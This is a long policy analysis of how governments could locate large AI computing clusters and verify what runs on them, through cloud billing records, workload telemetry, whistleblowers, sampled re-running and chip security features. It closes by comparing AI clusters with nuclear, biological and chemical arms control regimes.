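Epoch AI's map covers much more than it did when Koopmanschap and Barten used it. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its sites held 46 per cent of the AI computing power in use worldwide, up from 15 per cent of the computing power delivered by November 2025. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 30 to 79 per cent, because both the sites and the world total are estimates. By the central estimate, roughly half of the world's AI computing power is still missing from the best public map. Much of it is probably in ordinary commercial sites below 100 MW, which Epoch AI considers numerous enough to hold a significant amount in total.

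The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the chips sold in 2026 have more computing power than all those sold before. If the untraced share has stayed the same, the ceiling on a hidden cluster has more than doubled, to well over 2 million H100-equivalents. A cluster that large would need far more power and cooling than any site on Epoch's list, so satellite imagery sets a much lower ceiling than the chip data does.

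### Known campuses and hidden sites

None of these methods, except information from a well-placed insider, shows what a cluster computes, because the cluster looks the same from outside whatever job is running. Outsiders often have to guess even who the customer is, so Epoch AI has to model how much computing power the five leading American developers use.

The Abu Dhabi campus's location and planned size are already public, so outside methods add little, but satellites can still check the claims about its size. If the UAE declared 200 MW and enough cooling for 600 MW appeared, analysts would notice, though they could easily miss an extra 50 MW. Finding out which jobs the tenants and the host run on the declared 200 MW requires access to the site or its records.

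Locating a hidden site is the hard part, but finding one would prove little today. No host has promised to declare all its clusters, and companies keep many legitimate sites quiet for commercial reasons. An undisclosed 50 MW cluster would be strong evidence of bad faith only if its host had first agreed to declare it.

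## Checking what a cluster is used for

Knowing where a cluster is doesn't reveal what it computes. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) notes that harmful and beneficial training use the same hardware. Checking what a cluster is used for requires three things. The operator has to declare what the cluster does, so that there is a statement to check. Some of the evidence has to come from the cluster's chips, because the operator could otherwise hand over genuine records from a different machine. Finally, there has to be a test that a false declaration would probably fail.

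Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper released before peer review, break the task down into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the agreed rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large job on the side.
- No large undeclared cluster exists.

Someone who wants to cheat only has to defeat one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest one. "Large" here means thousands of chips running for several months, and most of the methods are too imprecise for smaller jobs.

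Baker and colleagues group the most promising methods into six layers, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims by itself. The table orders the layers roughly by how much cooperation they need.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, hacking | In use | Nothing by agreement |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations to inspectors in private | Could start soon | Staff see some of the declarations and meet inspectors |
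| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon | Answers to an agreed set of questions |
| Sensors and re-running | Sensors measure power and similar signals, and trusted machines repeat parts of the declared work | Technical problems unsolved | Code, data and weights, inside a secured site |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The copied data, for confidential analysis |
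| Chip security features | Chips log their own activity and sign the logs | Basic features exist, but probably wouldn't withstand a state | The fullest view of code and data, for confidential analysis |

The cloud provider's own bookkeeping is not on the list, but checking would probably start there because the records already exist.

### What a provider's records show

A company that rents out chips has to know who rents them, how many and for how long so that it can bill its customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers also record the cluster's power use and network traffic to keep the machines healthy. In six interviews for the paper, large and small providers said they often use such data to understand what customers are running. Providers normally don't look at a customer's code or data unless the law compels them or the cluster needs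 repair.

A provider can calculate the maximum size of a customer's training run from billing records alone. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days cannot have done more than 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit speed. This maximum covers everything the customer ran, so the provider doesn't need to identify the job. The customer can also hardly falsify the number of machines it pays for. Measuring how busy the chips were makes the estimate more accurate. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting.

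A customer could try to stay below a legal threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes, from an analysis of possible scenarios, that providers could probably detect this. But each provider would first have to recognise which jobs on its own machines are training.

### Telling training from inference

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider should see tens of thousands of chips in a large pretraining run working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and having little contact with the internet. In earlier research, programs trained on such signals told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would hold in a commercial data centre, where jobs and machines vary more. They also think a 5 per cent error rate may be too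 high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A trial published in June 2026 also covered customers who try to hide what they are doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. Taking these readings doesn't slow the chips or expose data or weights. A program used the readings to separate training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about one training run in 90 and raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of the other jobs.

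Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways over five rounds, improving the program after each round. To see how it would handle a new type of disguise, they left one type out of the program's training and tested the program on that type. Average accuracy was still 92 per cent, but it fell below 90 per cent for five of the 20 disguises and ranged from 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest cases.

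The trial used at most eight chips at a time, so its results may not carry over to a cluster of 150,000. Large runs could be easier to recognise, since the program detected nearly all the training jobs that used several chips. The trial also relied on nobody tampering with the readings. That assumption is reasonable when a provider watches a tenant, because the provider controls the machines, but not when the operator is the suspect, such as a government running a secret project on its own cluster. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would then depend on hardware that the operator cannot alter.

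Even a perfect workload classifier would leave much unknown about how a cluster is used. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and so would mass surveillance or a cyber campaign. The classifier might not distinguish a cluster that processes intercepted messages from one that summarises business documents. The US exemption for recommendation systems creates a similar problem. Companies train those systems as well as run them, so detecting training would not show whether ByteDance was also building a language model. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to confirm any of their four claims in full.

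Monitoring by cloud providers helps the US government only while tenants stay with providers it can question. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists visibility into Chinese companies' activities as one advantage of leaving their cloud access unregulated. If the November rule drives those companies to Chinese-run data centres, American officials will lose that visibility.

### What staff can reveal

Employees may know who ordered a model and why, information that no meter records. Many people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that employees should be able to check some of their employer's declarations against what they have seen, and should meet inspectors regularly in person so that a government can't easily silence them. Limiting inspectors' questions to an agreed scope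 would protect trade secrets.

These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A state could give the forbidden part of a project to a small, vetted group, and the number of people needed will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. The personal risk of reporting also differs between countries. An engineer might not feel safe reporting on a cluster that belongs to the ruler's company, even after many private meetings.

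Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the host's consent. But they can rarely show others how they know something, so a smaller state would have to take a larger state's word for it.

### Re-running part of a training run

A verifier can also test a declaration by repeating some of the work. Shavit's proposal has four steps:

1. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, copies the weights in the chip's memory and records a short digital fingerprint of them.
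2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript behind each one.
4. Trusted machines repeat parts of the transcript to see whether they lead to roughly the same weights.

The weights have to be recorded at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless ones just in time. The test works if a developer cannot invent a harmless training history that produces the same millions of weights. Shavit thinks it plausible that they cannot, but has not proved it. Repeated runs are unlikely to match exactly, so inspectors also have to decide how much difference to accept.

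Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share *q* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and each of those chips kept a fingerprint of it, the probability that *n* random inspections miss the run is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If a fifth of the chips were involved, 11 inspections give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. If 1 per cent were involved, the same chance requires about 230 inspections.

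Shavit's fuller calculation allows for chips that happened to save nothing. For an owner with 100,000 chips, inspecting about 60 a year would be enough if the threshold were 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but about 24,000 would need inspecting if the threshold were the compute used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, so to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have to set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

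He estimated that policing a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. He assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s, but sales in 2026 have probably pushed the stock above that. The number of inspectors needed grows with the stock, but it would remain small for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

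Inspectors are easier to provide than the technology the checks depend on. Shavit presents his scheme as an outline with open problems, and many chips now in use lack the security features it needs. He also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing on the same chips, so owners would have to be allowed to exempt some chips. Because the transcript contains nearly everything a rival would want to steal, the machines that repeat the work also have to be secure enough for both sides to trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

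### Inspectors, sensors and network taps

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that would show if anyone moved them. This would confirm that the declared chips are present and remain in place, which matters a great deal for detecting smuggling, but it would not show what jobs the chips run. Owners who don't want inspectors in the building could send chips selected for inspection to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests.

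Inspectors could also learn about a cluster's work from sensors attached outside the chips. An inspector would use power draw and similar measurements to estimate how much computing took place, subtract the amount used by declared jobs, and ask about any large remainder. The main advantage of these sensors is that operators could fit them to existing chips. Their main weakness is imprecision, because the inspector has to infer a chip's activity from the outside. Baker and colleagues think small error margins might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean 150,000 sensors in the 200 MW cluster. One sensor per server rack would be far cheaper but less exact.

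Network taps copy some of the data that passes between servers or chips. Inspectors can also use them to check inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of logging a model's input and output text, then repeating the job on a second cluster to confirm that the declared model produced the output. Taps are of little use if the data is encrypted and the inspector has no key. The strongest versions would also require changes to networking hardware that chip makers regard as proprietary.

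The operator may fear that such a device contains spying equipment, and the inspector may fear that the operator has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues propose using simple designs that both sides examine, dismantling random samples and keeping the devices off the internet. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of a secure processor attached to each chip could be ready in under two years. But in mid-2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures as work to be done.

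### Functions built into chips

A chip that reported its own activity accurately would make most of the other equipment unnecessary. The two most important features for this are secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved control software, which could include software that logs what the chip does. Confidential computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing the data to anyone. An inspector could use it to test a model for dangerous skills and learn only whether the model passed, so the developer could keep the weights secret. With both features, chips could sign certificates stating which data and code produced a model.

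Parts of this already work. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced forms of confidential computing, and AISI piloted the technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot's partners were willing, so it doesn't show that the technology could check a government that wants to cheat and has the chips in its own building. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such features as mixed at best, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. At the $30,000 per H100 they cite, replacing the chips in the 200 MW cluster would cost $4.5 billion.

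Verification would also require Chinese officials to trust logs from chips designed in California and American officials to trust logs from chips designed by Huawei. Under some proposals, chips would also block forbidden work. That would give whoever approves the work power over another country's computing, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone could use that power.

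### A declared 20-day run

Suppose a tenant declares that it used the whole 200 MW cluster for one training run lasting 20 days. With 150,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the run comes to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold in California's law. An inspector would expect the records to agree on several points:

- The bill shows 150,000 chips for 480 hours, or 72 million chip-hours.
- The electricity meter shows a fairly steady load and at most about 96 gigawatt-hours for the servers.
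- The network logs show regular exchanges among all the chips and little traffic to the outside.
- The maintenance log shows faults and restarts. For a cluster this size, a perfect log would be suspicious.
- The saved versions of the weights follow one another in a way that trusted machines can reproduce.

The declared model also has to be big enough to account for the computation. Training one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which would account for it. If the tenant declared half as many parameters and the same data, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be unaccounted for. There might be an innocent explanation, such as poor utilisation, but the gap is five times the European threshold and an inspector should ask about it.

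Small discrepancies are harder to judge. If utilisation was really 38 per cent, the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP and no threshold applied. If the sensors leave 5 per cent of the computing unexplained, that is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 20 days, more than the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. At that rate, the unexplained computing would approach 10^26 FLOP in a year. So the inspector could rule out a second frontier run during those 20 days, but not a smaller run that was still useful.

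Repeating 1 per cent of the run would take 30 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s, whose chips would cost about $30 million. That sample may be enough if the tenant cannot predict which parts the inspector will choose.

If everything matches, the inspector knows the size of the run and, with access to the transcript, what the model learned from, but still doesn't know the model's purpose. Training data full of software flaws would suit a company that repairs them as well as an agency that exploits them. The inspector could test how well the finished model breaks into networks, but the result wouldn't show what its owner plans to do with it. The records of the run also can't show who will receive a copy of the weights, or whether someone will later remove the model's refusal training.

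### What each party would accept

The UAE would probably let inspectors see records about foreign tenants, since it already accepts American licence checks and gets more chips by reassuring Washington. It would be less willing to accept checks on its own ministries, and would be unlikely to let foreigners tap a network that carries military data. The United States would be just as reluctant to admit Emirati or Chinese inspectors to a cluster in Texas. An arrangement limited to commercial tenants is therefore the easiest to agree on, but it does not cover misuse by the host state.

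Operators have less to lose from sharing records they already keep, provided the law protects them from their customers' complaints and binds their competitors too. They would resist anything that slows the machines. A 1 per cent slowdown during the 20-day run would waste 720,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $1 million to $2 million at the rental prices used earlier. Rahman and Tajdari mention a rival monitoring method that reads more detailed signals but makes jobs take at least 13 times as long, which no operator would accept in regular service.

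A tenant such as OpenAI could accept a regulator knowing how many chips it used and for how long, but it would be far less willing to hand over transcripts. A trusted cluster that held the transcripts of several leading developers would be one of the most attractive targets for theft anywhere, and it would need to be at least as secure as the developers' own sites. Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem but is among the methods least proven against a determined state. Sensors inside the building are a reasonable compromise because they reveal less than transcripts and can work without an internet connection, which suits the isolated sites that security experts recommend.

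### Amounts and intentions

A large amount of computing requires chips, time and electricity, all of which an inspector can measure. Even a dishonest operator can't exceed the peak speed of its machines, so anyone who knows how many chips it has can calculate an upper limit on its computing without trusting it. Inspectors can't set a similar limit on what the operator intends to do with that computing. The intended use may also change after they leave, because the same weights can go to a different user without another large training run.

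Inspectors can narrow down what a cluster is used for. Shavit lists four things that monitoring could establish about a training run: how much computing it used, what kinds of data went in, which training settings the developer chose, and how the resulting model performs on tests. An agreement would have to put its rules in those terms. It could, for example, require tests before any model above a certain size goes into service, or forbid certain biological data in large runs. Baker and colleagues consider turning political aims into technical rules a separate unsolved problem, because a model can meet every rule and still be dangerous.

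The most useful promise the UAE could make about the 200 MW cluster is that nobody will use it for an undeclared training run above an agreed size. Compute accounting, chip counts and sampled re-running could one day make that promise credible to foreign governments. Emirati citizens who worry about surveillance would gain little from the promise, because surveillance does not require a large training run. To detect surveillance, an inspector would have to examine the messages going into the model.

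## Comparison with nuclear, biological and chemical technology

The strongest version of the claim is that very large AI clusters are on a par with nuclear, biological and chemical technology. This could mean that clusters can do as much harm, that similar controls would work on them, or that governments know as much about the danger of clusters as they knew about the dangers of the older technologies when they adopted controls on them. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, international inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories, although no factory could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon.

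### Uranium enrichment and separative work

Uranium enrichment is the closest parallel, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need about 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent. Modern plants spin uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges, each removing a little of the uranium-238.

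Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number of units depends on the amount of uranium and how thoroughly the plant sorts it, but not on the type of machine:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F is the weight in kilograms of the uranium that goes in (the feed), P that of the enriched product, and T that of the depleted waste (the tails). The small letters stand for the share of uranium-235 in each. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, assumes tails with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and calculates how much of the work towards a weapon goes into making reactor fuel:

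- Making 1 kg of reactor fuel with 5 per cent uranium-235 takes 7.29 SWU.
- Turning that fuel into 1 kg of 93 per cent uranium takes 19.7 kg of the fuel and another 58 SWU.
- The 19.7 kg of fuel had already taken 19.7 × 7.29 = 143.6 SWU.
- The fuel stage therefore accounts for 143.6 of 201.6 SWU, or 71 per cent.

Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while reactor fuel has 19, so most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed from reactor fuel. At 20 per cent enrichment, about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At 60 per cent, the level Iran had reached by 2025, Holdren puts the share at 97 per cent. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* attributes the tight international supervision of enrichment plants to the small amount of work that remains.

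### Breakout time

*Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, defines breakout time as the theoretical time a country would need to reconfigure an existing enrichment plant and produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. This definition excludes the time needed to design, build and deliver the weapon.

Breakout time depends heavily on the starting material. A plant with nearly 6,000 early centrifuges could make about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, or about 180 kg from uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent. For planning purposes, inspectors count 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a weapon, so the plant would need about eight months to make that much from natural uranium and about eight weeks from the enriched material.

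NTI doubts that governments plan around such figures. A state that breaks out at an inspected plant will almost certainly be caught, so states that cheat have preferred to "sneak out" by using a secret plant. All six countries found to have broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) through illicit nuclear work had secret facilities.

### How training differs from enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant and a trained model to enriched uranium. Training and enrichment are both long, expensive processes that outsiders could in principle monitor.

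A cluster is in one respect easier to monitor than an enrichment plant. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that supply a large power reactor draw only about 2 MW, yet they could enrich enough uranium for some 15 to 30 simple nuclear weapons a year. The 200 MW cluster draws about a hundred times as much power, so satellite analysts who would probably notice it could easily miss the centrifuges.

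AI has no agreed level at which it becomes dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection agency, treats uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, and that threshold can stay fixed because the physics of uranium doesn't change. The European and Californian compute thresholds differ tenfold, and the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Developers set their own capability levels, and Anthropic has already reworded one of its levels.

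AI models also have no equivalent of the line between reactor fuel and bomb material. Reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent cannot explode, so a state that wants a bomb has to do the remaining 29 per cent of the enrichment work, which gives inspectors a chance to catch it. A frontier model built for paying customers already has the skills an attacker wants, so the attacker only has to remove its safeguards.

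One could still estimate a breakout time for a cluster. A host that seized the 200 MW site would need months to train a frontier model, but perhaps only days to get one running if it also obtained usable weights. Neither estimate is of much use until someone defines which model counts as the weapon.

Inspectors of AI training clusters also have no equivalent of uranium to weigh. Uranium gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wiped surface years later. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border. A forbidden training run leaves only logs, which the operator controls.

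Finally, a model can be copied, and Sastry and colleagues see no parallel in nuclear history to the release of model weights. Plans for a bomb are often of little use without the nuclear material, whereas weights let a moderately skilled person skip the expensive training. Recovering stolen weights, unlike recovering stolen uranium, may not deprive the thief of them, because the thief may have other copies.

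### What nuclear inspectors find and miss

The NPT requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks that their nuclear declarations are correct and complete. A state declares how much material it has and where, and inspectors compare their own measurements with the records. The agency's glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear device (8 kg for plutonium). It defines "detection time" as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. For material that could go straight into a weapon, the agency aims for about a month. A thief with a fast connection could copy model weights in less than an hour, so scheduled inspections could not detect the copying in time.

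In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme even though it belonged to the NPT and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The programme used large electromagnets, a method that takes big buildings and an enormous amount of electricity. NTI suggests that foreign intelligence agencies missed it partly because they assumed nobody would choose such an inefficient method. It came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The size and power demand of a frontier cluster therefore don't guarantee that outsiders will recognise it, particularly if it doesn't look the way they expect.

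The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. NTI describes it as an expanded set of tools for checking that a state has no undeclared material. By the end of 2024, 137 states had an additional protocol in force. For 75 of the 190 states where it worked, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. The other 115 weren't necessarily cheating, since in many of them the agency had too little access or information to rule out undeclared material.

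Inspectors in Iran have lost track of nuclear material they had already measured. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran has since refused access to the bombed sites and hasn't said what happened to the stock. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency says it cannot rule out that material has been diverted, and in September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

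Iran's refusal is alarming partly because earlier inspections established how much is missing. If the UAE closed a cluster to visitors, foreign governments would have no comparable record of which models it held.

AI closely parallels nuclear technology in that once the product of a large, visible facility is missing, the remaining work can be done at a small site. Iran had already used about 55,000 separative work units (SWU) to produce its 440 kg stock of enriched uranium, and Holdren calculates that enriching all of it to 93 per cent would take only another 1,500. A small hidden plant with about 1 per cent of Iran's former centrifuges could do that in roughly a year. Similarly, someone with stolen frontier weights doesn't need a frontier cluster to run them. One per cent of the chips in the 200 MW cluster could in principle run about 20,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

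Large AI clusters are few enough that their number does not prevent inspection. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a recent year and checked over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres has 96 entries.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but no global agency carries out inspections or enforces the ban, as Klyman and Piliero note in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024).

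The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1974, two years after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five plants that could make either civil or military products. Its scientists engineered microbes to resist antibiotics. Soviet planners had also been hiding reserve capacity for biological weapons inside new civil factories since the 1950s.

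Anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders who doubted this could not disprove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times the size that Western intelligence had suspected. Another senior scientist defected in 1992 and confirmed his account, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year. The Biological Weapons Convention had taken effect in 1975, so the Soviet Union had violated it for more than 14 years before an insider revealed the programme's size, and an official admission took about 17 years.

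The hundreds of people who work on a frontier model might not expose a secret AI project, since tens of thousands of Biopreparat employees kept theirs secret for years. The state controlled travel and the press, and many employees would have known only about their own part of the work.

The Sverdlovsk accident is also a warning because, although it was visible from outside, an opaque state could offer an innocent explanation and stop anyone from checking it. Similarly, a host whose AI agents broke into a foreign network could blame ordinary criminals and refuse to release the logs.

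Inspectors might still have missed the programme. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections apply to inspecting AI clusters. However, some of the biological work could be done in modest laboratories, whereas a frontier training run requires a large site or several linked ones.

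### The chemical weapons treaty

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verify compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since April 1997. Member states must declare their chemical weapons and many civil factories, and the inspectors visit the factories and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

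The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach to dual use may suit AI better than the nuclear approach. The convention classes any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Inspectors can therefore check whether the amount makes sense for the declared business, without needing a fixed line between civil and military chemicals. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly check whether a cluster's size and workload fit its declared use, although they couldn't take a physical sample as chemical inspectors can.

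Syria joined the treaty in autumn 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had removed the declared chemicals from the country by the following summer. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin again in March 2017, so Syria had either kept some of its stock or made more. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that it might have more than 100 suspected sites to check.

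Part of Syria's chemical weapons programme stayed hidden for about three and a half years, compared with more than 14 for the Soviet biological programme. Inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration, but Syria exposed the hidden part mostly by using the weapons, which the Soviet Union never did on any comparable scale. Two cases are also too few to establish that inspections made the difference. The Syrian case does show, however, that inspectors can confirm the destruction of everything a state declares without knowing how much it left out.

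The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state made such a demand in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because states fear making a false accusation or facing a demand in return. A similar right to inspect AI clusters could go unused for the same reasons.

### The published arguments over the comparison

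Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case that governments can control computing power. Data and methods are easy to share, but large numbers of chips are detectable, anyone with access can count them, and their owners can deny others use of them. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one to three, according to a summary from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where some of Sastry's co-authors work.

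Sastry and colleagues are making an argument about control. They don't claim that a cluster can do as much harm as an enrichment plant, so citing them for that claim is a misreading. The 19 contributors, several from OpenAI, also disagree about which of the possible controls are desirable.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kahn and Horowitz reject the non-proliferation model for AI. They point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology is best known for weapons and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Controlling AI in the same way would therefore interfere with far more legitimate activity than nuclear controls do.

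Supporters of controls can reply that only large clusters need monitoring. According to the Leverhulme summary, AI data-centre chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. This reply works well for large training runs but poorly for misuse of finished models. A nuclear regulator can monitor a power station without monitoring the households that use its electricity, but finding out whether a cluster is being used for surveillance or cyber attacks requires looking at its customers' work.

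Kahn and Horowitz also argue that AI has no scarce input like plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but they are smuggled despite controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalents. The contrast with uranium is weaker than they suggest. According to NTI, uranium deposits exist all over the world. The hard part is enrichment, which, like AI training, depends on specialised machines.

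Their point about smuggling is better, because a leak of chips is more tolerable than a leak of weapons-grade uranium. Epoch AI's central estimate of 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3.5 per cent of the world total that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Losing that share of weapons-grade uranium would be disastrous, since 25 kg can be enough for a bomb. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, though together they would fill more than four 200 MW clusters. The two sides are closer on the value of buying time than their titles suggest. Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls can delay competitors, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does.

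The hardest objection to answer is that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, so there may be no moment at which a state has "broken out". An old AI model doesn't transform a country's position the way even one old, crude nuclear weapon does. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence could create such a moment, but they call the idea "ambiguous and unproven". Aschenbrenner's comparison with the bomb depends on that idea. Readers who share his forecast can reject the objection, but others have little reason to treat the 200 MW cluster as a bomb factory.

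In AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz propose relying on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. This would work for a company that needs approval to sell a product, but much less well for a government that secretly uses its own cluster, because it isn't seeking approval.

Klyman and Piliero take a position between the two. They agree that bombs and large models both depend on finite physical inputs and that governments can limit who builds the strongest models. But they expect that almost nothing will stop a model from spreading once it is out. They also argue that AI lacks the "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a model that helps design medicines could also help make a nerve agent.

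Comparisons with nuclear technology overstate how sharply it divides civil from military use. Holdren's calculation shows how much of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium is already done at civil enrichment levels, and NTI notes that only legal prohibitions, not technical barriers, stop a state with an enrichment plant from enriching uranium further. The dividing line is valuable because inspectors can measure when a state has crossed it.

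Klyman and Piliero want governments to limit behaviour when they can't limit the technology. Their models include the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which requires warning of dangerous manoeuvres. They would adapt it to require notice of large training runs. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states answerable for what their companies do. A similar rule for AI would give a host such as Malaysia a reason to find out what its foreign tenants are training. A bare promise of good behaviour is less useful. They cite the 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme for years in breach of a promise that nobody checked.

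*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers a reply to all the critics of the comparison. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many don't depend on the two technologies being alike. They use nuclear history for its concepts, for warnings about what won't work, and to get ambitious proposals considered. The sample favours this conclusion, because Hatz included only works that made recommendations based on the nuclear case. Still, she is right that a comparison can be useful even when it fails. For example, a negotiator who asks what the "significant quantity" of AI would be, and finds no answer, learns what an agreement would have to settle first.

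### The comparison by feature

The last column of the table gives a judgment of how AI clusters compare on each feature, based on the evidence up to December 2026.

| Feature | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | AI clusters | How AI clusters look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Microbes and equipment widely available | Many ingredients have ordinary uses | Advanced chips, from very few makers | Less dangerous than biology or chemistry; close to nuclear |
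| Visible facility | Reactors are visible; centrifuge plants can be small and underground | Often ordinary laboratories | Resembles other chemical plants | Frontier sites are visible; small sites are not | Less dangerous at frontier scale |
| Measurable line between civil and military use | Enrichment level and weight | None; depends on purpose | Partial; type, quantity and purpose | None agreed | More dangerous than nuclear or chemical; similar to biology |
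| Ease of copying the product | Impossible | A sample can multiply | Every tonne has to be made | Exact copies in minutes | More dangerous than all three |
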